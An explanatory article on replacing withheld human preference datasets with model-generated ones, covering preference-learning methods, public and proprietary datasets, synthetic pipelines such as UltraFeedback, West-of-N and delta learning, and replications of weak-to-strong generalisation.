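# Synthetic preference data as a substitute for unreleased human-labelled alignment datasets

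## What is a preference dataset, and why is the original often unavailable?

A preference dataset records which of two answers to the same prompt people liked better. Developers use these datasets in alignment, which means making a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) behave as its users and makers intend. Much of what researchers know about training on preferences comes from a small number of human-labelled datasets, and the companies that paid for some of the best known have never released them. Anyone who wants to repeat or extend a result that rests on withheld data needs a replacement. This is often a substitute dataset, in which another language model has written the prompts, the answers or the labels. The original dataset is the human-labelled data behind a published result, whether or not it has been released.

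### One preference pair and what training does with it

A preference dataset consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, gives an example. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, when he will cycle to the beach with a girl the next day. One model's summary mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another model's summary adds that the date is his first, that they are cycling and that he is nervous. Labellers judged summaries by how faithfully they conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. If a labeller picks the fuller summary here, the post is the prompt, the fuller summary is the chosen answer, and the other is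 the rejected answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model, the student, to imitate given answers. Applied to this pair, it raises the probability that the student assigns to the chosen summary by minimising −log p(chosen | prompt), averaged over the dataset. It does not use the rejected summary. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses only the chosen answers as SFT data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, instead uses good answers that people wrote for about 13,000 prompts.

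A reward model makes use of both answers. It is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the fuller summary scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the fuller one is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is 0.31 in the example and would have been 1.31 had the labeller preferred the other summary, so unlikely labels change the model more than likely ones. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shift the scores after training so that the human-written summaries average zero.

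The reward model then stands in for the labeller. The student writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score, β log[p(answer) / p₀(answer)], where p is the student's probability for the answer, p₀ is that of the SFT model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the student from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. This helps prevent overoptimisation, where higher reward-model scores go with worse answers by the true standard.

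Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It keeps the SFT model as a frozen reference and works from the quantity

Δ = log[p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

Training minimises −log σ(βΔ), which is Bradley–Terry again with β times the log ratio in place of the score. At the start, the student and the frozen copy are identical, so Δ is zero and the predicted preference is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the chosen summary and halves that of the rejected one, Δ becomes log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the predicted preference rises only to 53%. A small β therefore lets the student move far from the frozen copy before the predicted preference nears 100%.

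Researchers usually test whether this worked by computing a win rate, the share of prompts on which people or a model prefer the student's answer to a reference answer. In the summarisation study, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size trained with SFT alone. Researchers now commonly use a judge, a language model that chooses between answers, instead of people. Banerjee and colleagues run their judge over 2,048 test prompts, using the answer that people had chosen in the original test set as the reference, and shuffle the order of the two answers because judges can favour a position. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reference, since 50% against a strong one may be a better result than 80% against a weak one.

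### The human-labelled sets that are public

The summarisation comparisons were an early release and remain in use. OpenAI's researchers recruited labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, was 77% between labellers and researchers and 73% among the researchers. In *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), a model answered questions using a web browser, and people compared its answers, which came with supporting extracts. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons and released the 19,578 it had marked as suitable for reward modelling.

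For Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Workers chose the better reply for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and vetted them by the quality of their writing, not by their labels. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Only the helpfulness part was available at publication, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used both parts, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists the dataset as openly available.

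The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses Reddit votes instead of hired labellers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes each pair as two comments under the same post, where the preferred comment was written later but has the higher score. This matters because earlier comments have had longer to gather votes. The dataset is large and its answers were written by people, but Reddit users may upvote a joke as readily as good advice, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found no meaningful gain from training on SHP after correcting for length.

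HelpSteer3-Preference, which Nvidia released in March 2025, is the most carefully built of the large sets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) took prompts from real chatbot conversations, generated answers with 17 models, and had three to five people judge each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better". They used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. They then kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, so the published labels show more agreement than there was among the annotators.

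Other releases are more specialised. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has two expert and two crowdworker judgements for each pair. PRISM also records who the annotators are, so that researchers can study how preferences differ between groups, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, which had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) include some Arena preferences in the public data they study in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. OpenAI has published CoVal, part of its *Public input on model behavior*, which combines synthetic prompts on value-laden questions with people's assessments of four candidate answers and their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several human-judged test sets from 2025,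 including SCAN-HPD, which uses majority vote, and LitBench, which uses upvotes.

Researchers still use the older datasets alongside these newer ones. For human data, Banerjee and colleagues used HelpSteer3 and three datasets from 2022 or earlier in their November 2026 work. Wang and colleagues complain that the early general-purpose datasets pair simple prompts with answers from models that are weak by 2025 standards.

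### What the companies kept

For InstructGPT, 40 contractors ranked several answers at a time. A ranking of four answers, as in the paper's diagram, contains six preference pairs, so the 33,000 prompts must have yielded many more than 33,000 pairs. OpenAI published the method but not the rankings. The comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models are also private. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which used them to test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, describes them as "proprietary". *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its chat model of the same name. Meta released the model without the comparisons.

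| Original dataset | Size | Answers from | Preference from | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR | 64,832 comparisons | Models and Reddit authors | Trained labellers | Public | Stiennon and colleagues |
| WebGPT | 19,578 comparisons | Mostly models with a web browser | Hired labellers | Public | Nakano and colleagues |
| Anthropic HH | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | Public | Bai and colleagues |
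| SHP | 385,000 comparisons | Reddit users | Reddit votes | Public | *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | 17 models | Three to five annotators per pair | Public | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | Models | Two experts and two crowdworkers per pair | Public | *ResponseRank* |
| InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | OpenAI's models | 40 contractors | Withheld | Ouyang and colleagues |
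| ChatGPT | — | OpenAI's models | Human annotators | Withheld | Burns and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | Over 1 million comparisons | Successive Llama 2 models | Human annotators | Withheld | *Llama 2* |

Meta has been the most open about its reasons, writing in its published answers to questions about Llama 2 that its data mixes are "intentionally withheld for competitive reasons". The remark covers training data in general, but it fits preference comparisons well. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to annotate data even though they have the strongest models, which suggests that such data is still commercially valuable. Shen and colleagues observe that technical reports on leading models stress the quality of preference data but give almost no details about it.

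Privacy is a separate obstacle, more for the prompts than for the labels. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford-led project that simulates human feedback, had access to real user instructions from a public chatbot demonstration but did not release them because of privacy concerns. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI customers, who had been told that their data could be used to train further models, but this did not amount to agreeing to publication. Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from the training prompts and published invented examples modelled on real ones. Privacy probably influenced the decision to withhold the rankings, though their commercial value would have been reason enough.

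Cost matters mostly because it stops outsiders from collecting the data again. Banerjee and colleagues estimate, based on an earlier crowdworking project, that a human comparison costs about $1.30 in labour alone. At that rate, a dataset the size of OpenAI's summarisation data would cost about $84,000, and one the size of Llama 2's over $1.3 million. Using expert annotators, or several per pair, would cost more. Even with the money, an outsider could not collect the same dataset. The Llama 2 annotators compared answers from successive versions of the model, and as the versions improved, they increasingly found the two answers nearly equal. An outsider without those intermediate versions can't recreate that change.

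Bai and colleagues took the opposite view of ownership and hoped that releasing alignment data would become standard practice among researchers working on safe AI.

### Four uses of a substitute

Whether a substitute dataset is faithful enough depends on its use, and a dataset that serves one use well can be useless for another.

Someone who only wants to train a good model needs a dataset that leads the student to give answers people like, whether or not it resembles the original. A substitute with harder prompts and better answers than HH would be an improvement, though the quality of its labels limits how good it can be. Wang and colleagues grant that labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 improved on low-quality human ones, but point out that a dataset labelled this way is limited by GPT-4's accuracy as an annotator, which is 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements.

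To repeat a published result, a substitute dataset has to match the original in whatever the result depends on, including its faults. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed on HH labels 63% of the time, so training a reward model on cleaner data from one consistent judge would be a different experiment. The prompts matter as well. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of their model on two large public collections of language tasks, and both did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the plain SFT model. This evidence is indirect, because those collections held worked tasks rather than preference pairs, but it shows how much public prompts can differ from real ones. A researcher without the original cannot measure how closely a substitute matches it, and has only the published description to go on, such as the InstructGPT paper's breakdown of its prompts by use: 45.6% generation, 12.4% open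 questions, 11.2% brainstorming, and so on.

Simulated preference data is adequate for comparing training methods if it ranks them in the same order as human data would, even if the absolute numbers differ. Dubois and colleagues write that their goal is "not to train a good model with simulated data" but to learn which algorithms and settings work and apply that to human data. A bias that lowers every method's win rate by the same amount is therefore harmless, but a bias towards long answers is harmful if one method produces longer answers than the rest.

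Label errors matter most when the dataset is used for evaluation, because the labels define success. Training can tolerate a lot of random error. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, their reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. In a test set, each wrong label causes a right answer to be scored as wrong. Systematic errors are worse, especially when the training data share them. Wang and colleagues give the example of RewardBench, where GPT-4 decided the correct answer for some of the harder chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. This makes the evaluation circular, because the standard of success comes from the same source as the training data.

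## How does a stronger model generate replacement preference data?

A language model can supply every part of a preference pair. Most projects collect prompts, obtain two or more answers to each, and then decide which answer is better. Weaknesses in one step carry into the next, since even a perfect judge can only choose between the answers it is given.

### Collecting the prompts

The cheapest way to get prompts is to reuse published ones. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets to build a preference dataset that later projects have reused and imitated. Of these, 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 10,000 came from each of two model-written sets. The rest came from question sets and older language tasks. One of the question sets was TruthfulQA, which researchers also use to test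 truthfulness. The Allen Institute for AI left those questions out when it reused the prompts for its open Tülu 3 models (*Tulu 3*, 2024).

A developer who needs a particular kind of prompt can have a model write it. A model given the same request a thousand times tends to return variations on a few themes, so developers give it a different invented persona each time, such as a hospital pharmacist or a football referee, and ask what that person would want. Tülu 3 used persona prompts to teach precise instruction following. Each prompt included constraints, such as a word limit. GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to relax one of them, and an answer to the relaxed version, which broke the original's rules, became the rejected answer. Nearly 20,000 such pairs raised scores on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers obey their constraints. Persona pairs for maths and code did not improve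 results in those areas.

The method in *Magpie* (2024) needs no seed prompts. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which markers show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Magpie sends only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues the text with what is most plausible there, a user's request. The program then submits that request as a normal prompt to get an answer. With some randomness in the sampling, repeating this produces hundreds of thousands of different prompts. Models trained on no more than 400,000 of the resulting examples got better results than the official chat versions, whose developers had used more than 10 million.

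Magpie's prompts reflect the user messages its generator learned to predict, which may differ from what a given product's users ask. The early Magpie sets contained few reasoning questions, so the team added a supplement to address weak results on reasoning. Some Magpie prompts also overlap with test items in RewardBench.

Making more pairs from the same prompts is a poor replacement for finding new ones. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, so the Tülu 3 team could expand 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by matching the answers in other combinations. The average score of the resulting student models hardly changed, and scores fell slightly on three tests. Adding new prompts did help. None of these projects tried to match the prompts behind a particular original dataset, but someone replacing InstructGPT's data would have to, for instance by sampling from a large pool of prompts until the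 mix of uses matched the published breakdown.

### Getting two answers worth comparing

Cui and colleagues drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to Alpaca 7B. They deliberately included models of several sizes from the same family. If all the good answers came from GPT-4, a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of quality. With strong and weak Llama models in the pool, the same style appears in both good and bad answers.

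Another approach samples a single model many times. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) generated 64 answers to each prompt with the student model, used a preference model to pick the best and worst, and kept only that pair. They had trained the preference model on half of an existing human dataset, and they added the new pairs to that half to train a better reward model. The student's own answers, called "on-policy", are useful here because they are the kind the reward model will later have to score.

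Pairing the best and worst responses matters because a preference model makes most of its mistakes on close calls. Pace and colleagues prove that if the model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, the chance that the best-and-worst pair is labelled correctly is at least 1 − 2ε in the limit of many samples. With ε = 0.1, that chance is at least 80%, provided the possible answers include a pair whose true preference is certain. On the Reddit summaries, the reward model trained on half the human data predicted held-out human choices correctly 70.9% of the time. Adding pairs made from two samples lowered this to 70.2%, while adding best-and-worst pairs raised it to 72.5%. The gains from best-and-worst pairs were at least as large as those from adding the other half of the human labels.

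West-of-N expands an existing set of preference labels, so a researcher without human labels must start with labels from a model. Pace and colleagues also tested this fully synthetic version and found that it did about as well on summarization as the version that started with human labels.

Researchers can also choose the preference label before the model writes the second answer. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model write one answer, decided whether a second should be better or worse, and asked the model to rewrite the first accordingly. They named the qualities to change in the request. For a Reddit summary, they might request worse coverage and accuracy.

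Their case for this rests on weighing two kinds of error. Suppose people would prefer answer B to answer A only 2% of the time, and a judge flips the true label 10% of the time. The judge's data then say "B is better" with probability 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 11.6%, almost six times as often as human data would. RMBoost avoids this error, but its second answer is one that a model wrote under orders, and the model might rarely have given it otherwise. The ratio

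p(second answer | prompt, first answer, label, instruction) / p(second answer | prompt)

measures this distortion. If it stays near 1, the method loses little by avoiding the judge.

Shen and colleagues tested the pairs by training reward models on them. On a question-answering dataset, Google's small Gemini-Nano-1 model reached 56.3% accuracy when trained on a judge's labels, 61.3% on RMBoost's pairs and 63.7% on human-labelled pairs. Training on both RMBoost's pairs and the human-labelled ones gave 68.0%. The order was the same for this reward model on two other datasets, although the "real" labels in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4.

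The calculation assumes that the model follows its instructions, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt in *PopAlign*. They built pairs using six methods that need no judge, then checked on 200 samples how often GPT-4 and PairRM, a public preference model, picked the intended answer.

| How the two answers differ | GPT-4 picks the intended one | PairRM picks the intended one |
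|---|---|---|
| The model first plans a good or a bad answer, then writes it | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| A 34B model against a 6B model from the same family | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| A model high on public leaderboards against a lower one of similar size | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| The prompt contains examples of good or of bad answers | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| The prompt has a short prefix asking for a good or a bad answer | 75.5% | 56.5% |
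| A revised answer against the first draft | 55.5% | 50.5% |

A model's revised answer is better than its first draft only slightly more than half the time. Writing a bad answer on purpose seems to be much easier for a model than improving on a genuine attempt, so preference pairs made by degrading an answer probably have more reliable labels.

Synthetic preference pairs can also be too easy to tell apart, so that a reward model learns to spot clumsy answers but not much about what people like. To avoid this, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, took the bad answers from the stronger of two DeepSeek models and the good ones from the weaker. They gave the stronger model a slightly off-topic rewrite of each prompt, so its reply was competent but missed the point of the original. Asking a strong model directly for subtly wrong answers did not work. They mixed these pairs with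 about 46,000 human-labelled ones from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which suggests that Nvidia still saw a use for human labels at the end of 2025.

### Labels and the errors in them

A judge can score each answer separately or choose between two. Scoring takes fewer judgements when a prompt has several answers, since four scores are enough to compare all six pairs of four answers, but it produces ties. Choosing between two answers is closer to what the human labellers did for most of the original datasets.

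Developers can also write down what the judge should look for. For Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, Anthropic wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. For each pair of answers, a program drew one principle at random and asked a model which answer fitted it better. The model's probabilities for the two options became the label, so an uncertain judgement produced a label near 50:50. In an earlier stage, the model used principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the rewrites became SFT data. Anthropic used this method for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

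Anyone can read and dispute written principles, which is an advantage for a new dataset. It is less of one for a substitute, because a model judging from a fixed list of principles applies one reading of "harmful", whereas the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH dataset each applied their own.

Judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, whatever the format. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the program always lists the larger model's answer first, that model gets a ten-point advantage. Shuffling the order removes the advantage but leaves wrong labels scattered at random. To catch them, the program has to query the judge twice, once in each order, and set aside the pairs where the verdict flips. Pace and colleagues used both orders in one of their evaluations and counted a flipped verdict as a draw.

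Majority voting reduces chance variation. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But errors from repeated calls to the same model are not independent. A judge biased towards long answers is biased on every call, so voting only makes the bias look like a consensus. Votes from different models help more, as long as the models do not share the bias.

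Filtering discards pairs that probably have the wrong label. Pace and colleagues dropped pairs on which their preference model was less confident, and in a separate test dropped answers that the student was unlikely to write. Each filter improved the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues, however, had found that keeping only the confident comparisons did harm when people supplied the labels. Pace and colleagues suspect that human labels on close comparisons still carry information, whereas a model's are closer to noise. The harm may also have come from having less data after filtering.

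A program can sometimes check answers directly, but the gain may still be small. The Tülu 3 team generated about 66,000 pairs with explicit constraints and kept the roughly 26,000 whose chosen answer met them. IFEval scores rose by one point, but the overall average fell slightly. Filtering also makes the data a less faithful imitation of an original dataset, because it removes the close comparisons that human labellers had to make.

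### From UltraFeedback to Tülu 3

GPT-4 labelled all the answers in UltraFeedback, and Cui and colleagues wrote its instructions to keep the scores consistent. It scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, because a judge that gives one overall score may weigh these differently each time. The instructions described what each score from 1 to 5 meant. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt together, so that it would apply the same standard to them, and had to give a reason for each score.

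To test whether this helped, the team also trained a reward model on single overall scores that GPT-4 gave to each answer separately. This model was about as accurate as the main reward model on three sets of human comparisons but less accurate on WebGPT's (62.0% against 65.2%).

The same tests measure how well GPT-4's labels predict human choices. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted 66.8% of human choices, averaged over the four sets, and adding three human-labelled training sets raised this to 71.0%. Almost all of the gain came from the tests that matched the added training sets. On WebGPT, which neither model was trained on, accuracy was 65.1% without the human data and 65.2% with it. This suggests that the human labels helped the reward model predict the choices of those particular labellers, or of Reddit's voters, but not of people in general.

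The Tülu 3 team kept the design but replaced the models. It trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 pairs. For most of these, four models from an updated pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. In 19,444 pairs, one of the answers came from the SFT student, because including such answers had improved results in tests.

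Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put the cost of GPT-4o's labels in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* at about $10,000, or roughly four cents a pair. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, so the same number of labels from people would cost about $350,000.

The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a student on each set of labels. The students' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Either the five judges were about equally accurate or they had similar preferences, and the scores don't show which.

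In another experiment, the team took the prompts from UltraFeedback and from two human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and used the pipeline to generate new answers and labels. Students trained on the regenerated data scored higher than students trained on the originals, so replacing a human dataset can improve training. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o labels better than people do, because the answers also changed and came from newer models.

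### Delta learning: no judge and no strong generator

Tülu 3's pipeline relies on something stronger than the student to supply good answers and good judgement. Geng and colleagues did without both. They first deleted from UltraFeedback every answer from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained Llama 3.2 3B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, as expected from imitating weaker models, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0.

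A toy experiment illustrates the effect by defining an answer's "quality" as its number of sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 such sections on average. After SFT on answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three sections beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, making almost every word a heading. DPO with the labels reversed resulted in 1.1 sections, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three sections resulted in 6.1.

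The student had learned that more sections are better, and nothing in the data indicated a limit. The same could happen with any accidental difference between chosen and rejected answers, such as length.

For the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues started from the same SFT model as Tülu 3 and used the same prompts, with some duplicates removed. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones. The labels depend only on which model is larger, and no judge evaluated the answers. They repeated this with two other pairs of small models.

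| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | — | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | — | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 over the original data is too small to mean much, since changing only the random seed moved the average of the Tülu 3 team's 8B SFT models by 0.3. Matching the original at all is surprising, because the student ended up almost six points ahead of the model whose answers it had learned to prefer, and generating the data took about 6% of the computation. Labelling by size does not explain the result, since GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on only 80.5% of the Qwen pairs and its labels still led to an average of 62.9.

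### Why two weak answers can teach a stronger student

SFT trains the student to imitate the chosen answer, including its faults. DPO compares the two answers, so faults they share have much less influence. The student mainly learns how the better answer differs from the worse one, and it can change its own answers in the same way whatever their current quality.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a far simpler model. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its true label is 1 if θ\*·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The student and two teachers each use their own direction in place of θ\*. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label, y₁, to the worse teacher's, y₂. One example changes the student's direction in proportion to

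(y₁ − y₂) x

which is zero whenever the teachers agree. Averaged over many inputs, the change points along θ₁ − θ₂, the difference between the teachers' directions after scaling both to length one.

Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the true direction. Accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π, so models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy have cosines of 0.31, 0.59 and 0.81. If the first and second teachers have cosines α₁ and α₂, the component of the change along the true direction is α₁ − α₂. This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are inaccurate. For teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, it is 0.28.

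The change also contains the teachers' own errors. These hurt the student only to the extent that they line up with errors it already makes. Training helps if

(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where α₀ is the student's cosine and the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy can improve a student that is already 80% accurate. Training still has to stop in time, before the teachers' errors build up. The weak point in carrying this over to language models is the word "unrelated", since models trained on much the same text are likely to share many of their errors.

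Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. The researchers suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of both answers, which is harmful when even the rejected answer is much better than anything the student would write.

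The student also learns any other differences between the two models that generate the pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into giving harmful answers than the 1.5B model. After the student trained on their pairs, its average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, below the 79.1 it reached with the original Tülu 3 data.

The generator therefore does not have to be stronger than the student if the training method compares answers. With SFT, students improved only when the generator was stronger than they were. With DPO, the best results needed chosen answers that were about as good as the student's own and better than the rejected ones. However, the student had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers during SFT, so the experiment does not cover a pipeline with no strong supervision at any stage.

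In delta learning, the preference label records only which response the larger model wrote. Such labels can help produce a good student model, but they cannot replace withheld human labels in an experiment about human judgement, because they do not record anyone's preference.

Two open models released in 2025, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (July) and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 (November), use part of the recipe. Both trained on pairs with a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Their developers used a strong generator for these pairs but no judge.

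### What providers allow

Contracts also restrict the choice of generator. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms bar customers from using its services to train competing models without its approval. A researcher who trains a reward model to repeat a published experiment is hardly competing with either company, but releasing a general chat model trained on the same data might count as competing.

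Open-weight models come with licences instead, and these vary even within a family. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta allowed this provided the name of any released model begins with "Llama". Alibaba published most of the Qwen 2.5 models under the permissive Apache licence but restricted the 3B model to non-commercial use. That model wrote the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset. Providers revise their terms often, so anyone generating a dataset should keep a copy of the version in force when they generate it.

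## What do researchers do when a study's data are withheld?

Researchers who cannot get a study's preference data can run the same experiment on public human comparisons, or have a model regenerate the missing data from the published description. A data holder willing to help can publish a synthetic version that protects the people in the original. Each of these options changes the experiment, which limits what a repeat can show.

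### Weak-to-strong generalisation on private comparisons

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem they could test immediately, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label a new set of examples. Then they trained the large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation.

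To measure it, Burns and colleagues also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling in their formula for the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

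Most of the data was public. On 22 language classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, while results on chess puzzles were mixed. The private data was the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, and the task was to predict which answer a person had preferred. On that task, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were trained with only a little more computing power than their supervisors.

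Two methods that helped on other tasks did little for reward modelling. The first adds a training term that encourages the student model to be confident even when it contradicts its supervisor. This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between the models was widest, but Burns and colleagues report that it does not work on the ChatGPT comparisons. The second method, passing the labels up through models of intermediate size, improved results in chess but not in reward modelling.

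The private data gave the study its least encouraging result, which is also the one closest to how companies align chatbots. OpenAI released code, but outsiders lack the comparison data and the GPT-4-family models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language tasks and found a positive performance gap recovered (PGR) on all but four of its datasets. This supports the general effect but leaves the result on human preferences untested.

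### The same test on public comparisons

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues tested weak-to-strong reward modelling on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small supervisor on half of each dataset, had it relabel the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the new labels. They kept Burns and colleagues' procedure but changed the comparisons and the models. GPT-4 labelled one of the helpfulness datasets, UltraFeedback, so the comparisons they switched to were not all human-labelled.

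The table gives the results of plain training on the supervisor's labels for the helpfulness datasets. The Llama supervisor has 1 billion parameters and the Qwen supervisor 1.7 billion.

| Dataset | Models | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% |
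| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −89% |

None of these is near 10%, but they don't overturn the original result. The 173% comes from a student that beat its supervisor by less than half a point, on a dataset where the ceiling was only a quarter of a point above the supervisor. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is that small, PGR is mostly noise. Noise in Anthropic's labels probably contributes to the problem, because it leaves a larger model little extra to learn.

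Le and colleagues then tested each student on the other datasets in its category. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 predicted 54.4% of the choices in Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% for a model trained directly on that dataset. A model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels instead of a weak supervisor's labels reached 61.0%. The change of dataset therefore accounts for 11.7 points of the 18.2-point shortfall, and the weak labels account for the rest. Averaged over all such tests, the change of dataset lowered accuracy by 5.22 points and the weak labels lowered it by 1.15.

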